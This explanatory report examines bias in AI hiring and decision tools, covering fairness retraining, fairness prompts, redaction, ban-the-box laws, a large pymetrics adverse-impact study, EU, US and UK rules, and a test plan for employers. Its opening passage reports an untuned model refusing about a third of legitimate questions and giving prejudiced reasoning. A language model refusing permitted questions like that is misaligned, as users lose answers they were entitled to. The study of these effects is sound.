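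Retraining may work better. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on 280 open questions about medicine, law, policy and education. Before retraining, the model handled group differences appropriately in 39.8 percent of its answers and refused to answer 34.3 percent of the questions. After retraining, the figures were 77.5 and 3.0 percent. The first round of training improved the model's conclusions but made its reasons for them worse. Asked whether a Catholic diocese could prefer Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, it correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". A second round corrected most such explanations, which an employer checking only the yes-or-no answers would have missed.

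A fairness instruction can also make a model add group information that the prompt didn't include. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) added one sentence about equity to medical exam questions and tested 47 models. The share of answers that mentioned a demographic detail missing from the question rose from 0.7 to 33.1 percent. Most of these mentions were harmless remarks about the general population, but in 2.4 percent of answers the added detail changed the model's choice, almost always to a wrong one. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed a woman's thyroid condition without the instruction, but got it wrong when the instruction led it to consider rates among "Black and Hispanic women". Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, so some of the wrong answers may have been wrong anyway, or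 the instruction may have corrected other answers.

### When missing facts lead to guesses

Hiding a fact about an individual can make a decision-maker rely on the average for that person's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Suppose an employer refuses to hire anyone with a criminal record, and 10 percent of applicants from one group and 30 percent from another have one. If the application form asks about records, the 70 percent of the second group with no record can prove it. Without the question, the employer may assume every member of that group has a 30 percent chance of having a record and reject them all.

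Many American states and cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on the application form. Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. At employers that had to drop the question, White applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43 percent more afterwards.

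Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, found that the laws reduced actual employment among young Black men with little education by 3.4 percentage points. That result is less secure, because Burton and Wasser, in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of laws and found a similar effect in one national survey but no clear effect in a larger one. The laws were meant to help people with criminal records, and supporters can also point to Agan and Starr's experiment, in which employers that asked about records called back applicants without one 63 percent more often than applicants with one.

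Ban-the-box laws hide a fact about the individual and leave the name, which signals race. Redaction is supposed to hide the group signals and keep the facts about the individual, so it need not cause the same problem, but a filter that deletes too much could. Suppose Lopez's application attributes her fourteen-month career break to maternity leave. Deleting "maternity" to hide her sex leaves an unexplained gap, which a model may treat like any other.

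Something similar may have happened in France, where the public employment service tried deleting names from résumés. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a trial that randomly gave participating firms either anonymous or ordinary résumés. The trial covered 598 job offers and 1,268 candidates, according to *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials. Firms became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when résumés were anonymous. The researchers' 2011 evaluation for the employment service put minority candidates' chance of an interview at about 1 in 10 with names and 1 in 22 without. Other candidates' chance rose from about 1 in 8 to 1 in 6 when names were removed.

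Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. The firms that volunteered may already have treated minority candidates comparatively well, so there was little discrimination for anonymity to prevent. Recruiters who knew that a candidate belonged to a minority may also have made allowances for weaknesses such as an employment gap, and anonymity stopped them from doing so. Neither explanation implies that anonymity would backfire at a firm that discriminates. In Gothenburg, Sweden, Åslund and Nordström Skans (2012) found that anonymous applications improved the chances of an interview for women and people of non-Western origin, though their study was not a randomized experiment.

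Many of the models in hiring experiments favour the groups that redaction is usually meant to protect, like the French volunteers and unlike the employers in Boston and Chicago. Deleting names from the Japanese résumés lowered women's scores. That may be the fair result, but a company that expects redaction to help women should know that it can do the opposite.

### Outcomes that nobody can count

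A company needs to know which group each applicant belongs to to find out whether its tool rejects one group more often. If it deletes that information everywhere, any unequal outcomes continue, but nobody can measure them.

The largest study of real hiring algorithms shows how much depends on group information. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, and a model trained on current employees' game results then either recommended them or didn't. Some positions shared a model, occasionally across companies. The study covers only one vendor's hiring algorithms and does not test chatbots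 or prompts. But the games did not openly reveal anyone's race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3 percent of applications from White applicants and 52.5 percent from Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, comfortably above the four-fifths mark. The picture changed when the researchers examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, which they checked with:

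z = (s₁ − s₂)/√( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant, but the researchers set a stricter standard because they tested many positions.

By that standard, 10.6 percent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3 percent on Asian applicants. These positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants. If the algorithms had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group for each of these jobs, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

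Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' plain-language account, explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, and 100 applicants from each group for each job:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
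|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Finance | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths test, yet the combined figures are perfectly equal.

That account's claim that the tools increase racial bias goes further than the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't compare the tools' results with human recruiters' decisions on the same applicants, and had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

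Missing data probably hid more cases. About 60 percent of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers tested a position only if at least 30 people in the group had reported theirs. For Black applicants, that left 772 of the 1,746 positions. Groups of 30 can also be too small for a large gap to be statistically significant. If 15 of 30 White applicants and 11 of 30 Black applicants pass, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.73, but z is only 1.04. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z is 3.30.

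The study also found a problem that no single employer could detect. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation, more than if the decisions had been independent. An applicant would need about 25 applications to be 99.9 percent sure of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Companies that all use the same language model might create a similar pattern, although this study can't show it.

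Lenders usually estimate applicants' race from surnames and addresses when nobody has asked for it. Sharma warns that such estimates can distort the gaps a company measures. Suppose that two groups are the same size, that 60 percent of one and 42 percent of the other pass, and that the estimate is right for 80 percent of each group. Then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 42 = 56.4 percent of people labelled as the first group pass, compared with 45.6 percent of those labelled as the second. The true ratio of pass rates is 0.70, but it appears as 0.81, just above the four-fifths mark. A company that has permanently deleted names and addresses can't make even this rough estimate.

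The solution is to keep group information but hide it from the model. An employer can ask applicants for it on a separate, voluntary form, store the answers where the hiring tool can't read them, and use them only to count results by group.

### What current rules require

In the United States, an employer risks disparate treatment if it gives a model someone's race or sex to use in a hiring decision. It can keep that information separate from the decision and use it to count outcomes without treating any applicant differently. The law on disparate impact is less settled. A 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of it, and the EEOC may soon withdraw its guidelines, though private and state cases remain possible.

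New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, provides for independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's guidance lets a vendor combine data from several employers, and its worked example seems to merge all the positions. Pymetrics could have passed an audit done that way. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately. They also say the law has had limited effect because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

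The European Union's AI Act classifies most hiring tools as high-risk and requires their providers to look for bias. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules leave the method undefined. Article 10(5) of the Act does allow a provider to use sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health for this purpose, but only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. The provider must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends. Sex and age are not on the EU's list of sensitive data, so recording Lopez's sex is legally simpler than recording her ethnicity.

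That permission covers providers of high-risk systems but not employers that only use them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to users and to other AI systems. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its high-risk duties. The same proposal would postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools. An employer therefore needs to check which version of the Act applies before it collects any data.

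The UK government's guidance *LLM Bias* is more specific, but it isn't law. Any tool that affects employment decisions starts at "high" risk. The required controls include instructions in the system prompt, filtering of outputs, counterfactual tests, a person involved in decisions, and retraining on more balanced data. Open-ended answers raise the risk by one level, so a tool that writes a paragraph about each applicant would count as "critical". It would also need human approval, a way for people to appeal, and a monthly external audit. A small employer that rents a model usually can't retrain it, so it could not meet all of these requirements.

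The guidance rates prompt instructions as a "moderate" reduction in bias with a low risk to usefulness. Both ratings look too favorable. Requests to be fair had almost no effect on pay recommendations in the PNAS experiment, and asking GPT-5.6 Luna to reconsider its answers lowered its score by up to 52 points on questions that required distinguishing between groups. However, the guidance treats prompts as only a baseline and calls for further controls in higher-risk uses.

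### A short test plan

These steps would suit an employer or other organisation that is about to use a language model for decisions about people.

1. Sort typical queries by whether the person's group should affect the answer. It shouldn't when the model scores a résumé, and it should when someone asks about medicine in pregnancy or describes discrimination. Where it should, have someone who knows the field write down the correct difference.

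2. Run matched pairs through the complete prompt, with the filter or fairness instruction on and then off. Maria and Mark Lopez should get the same score. A pregnant user and one who isn't pregnant should get the different answers that the expert wrote down. If the filter makes those two answers the same, exempt such queries from it.

3. Submit every query several times without changing anything. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely compare the answers that change with a person's group with those that change anyway. If 12 percent of decisions change when Maria becomes Mark, and 9 percent change when she stays Maria, only the extra 3 points suggest that her sex matters.

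4. Count refusals and non-answers separately for each group, and check that well-qualified applicants still score above weak ones. A tool can otherwise pass the pair test by giving everyone a 7.

5. Once the tool is in use, compare pass rates for each job, using group data that the model never receives. Report the number of applicants and the share who didn't state their group. Where a job has too few applicants for a meaningful comparison, rely on matched pairs for that job and don't hide it in a company-wide average.

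6. Before launch, write down how large a gap would lead the company to suspend the tool, and who has the authority to do it. Someone who chooses the limit after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just above them.
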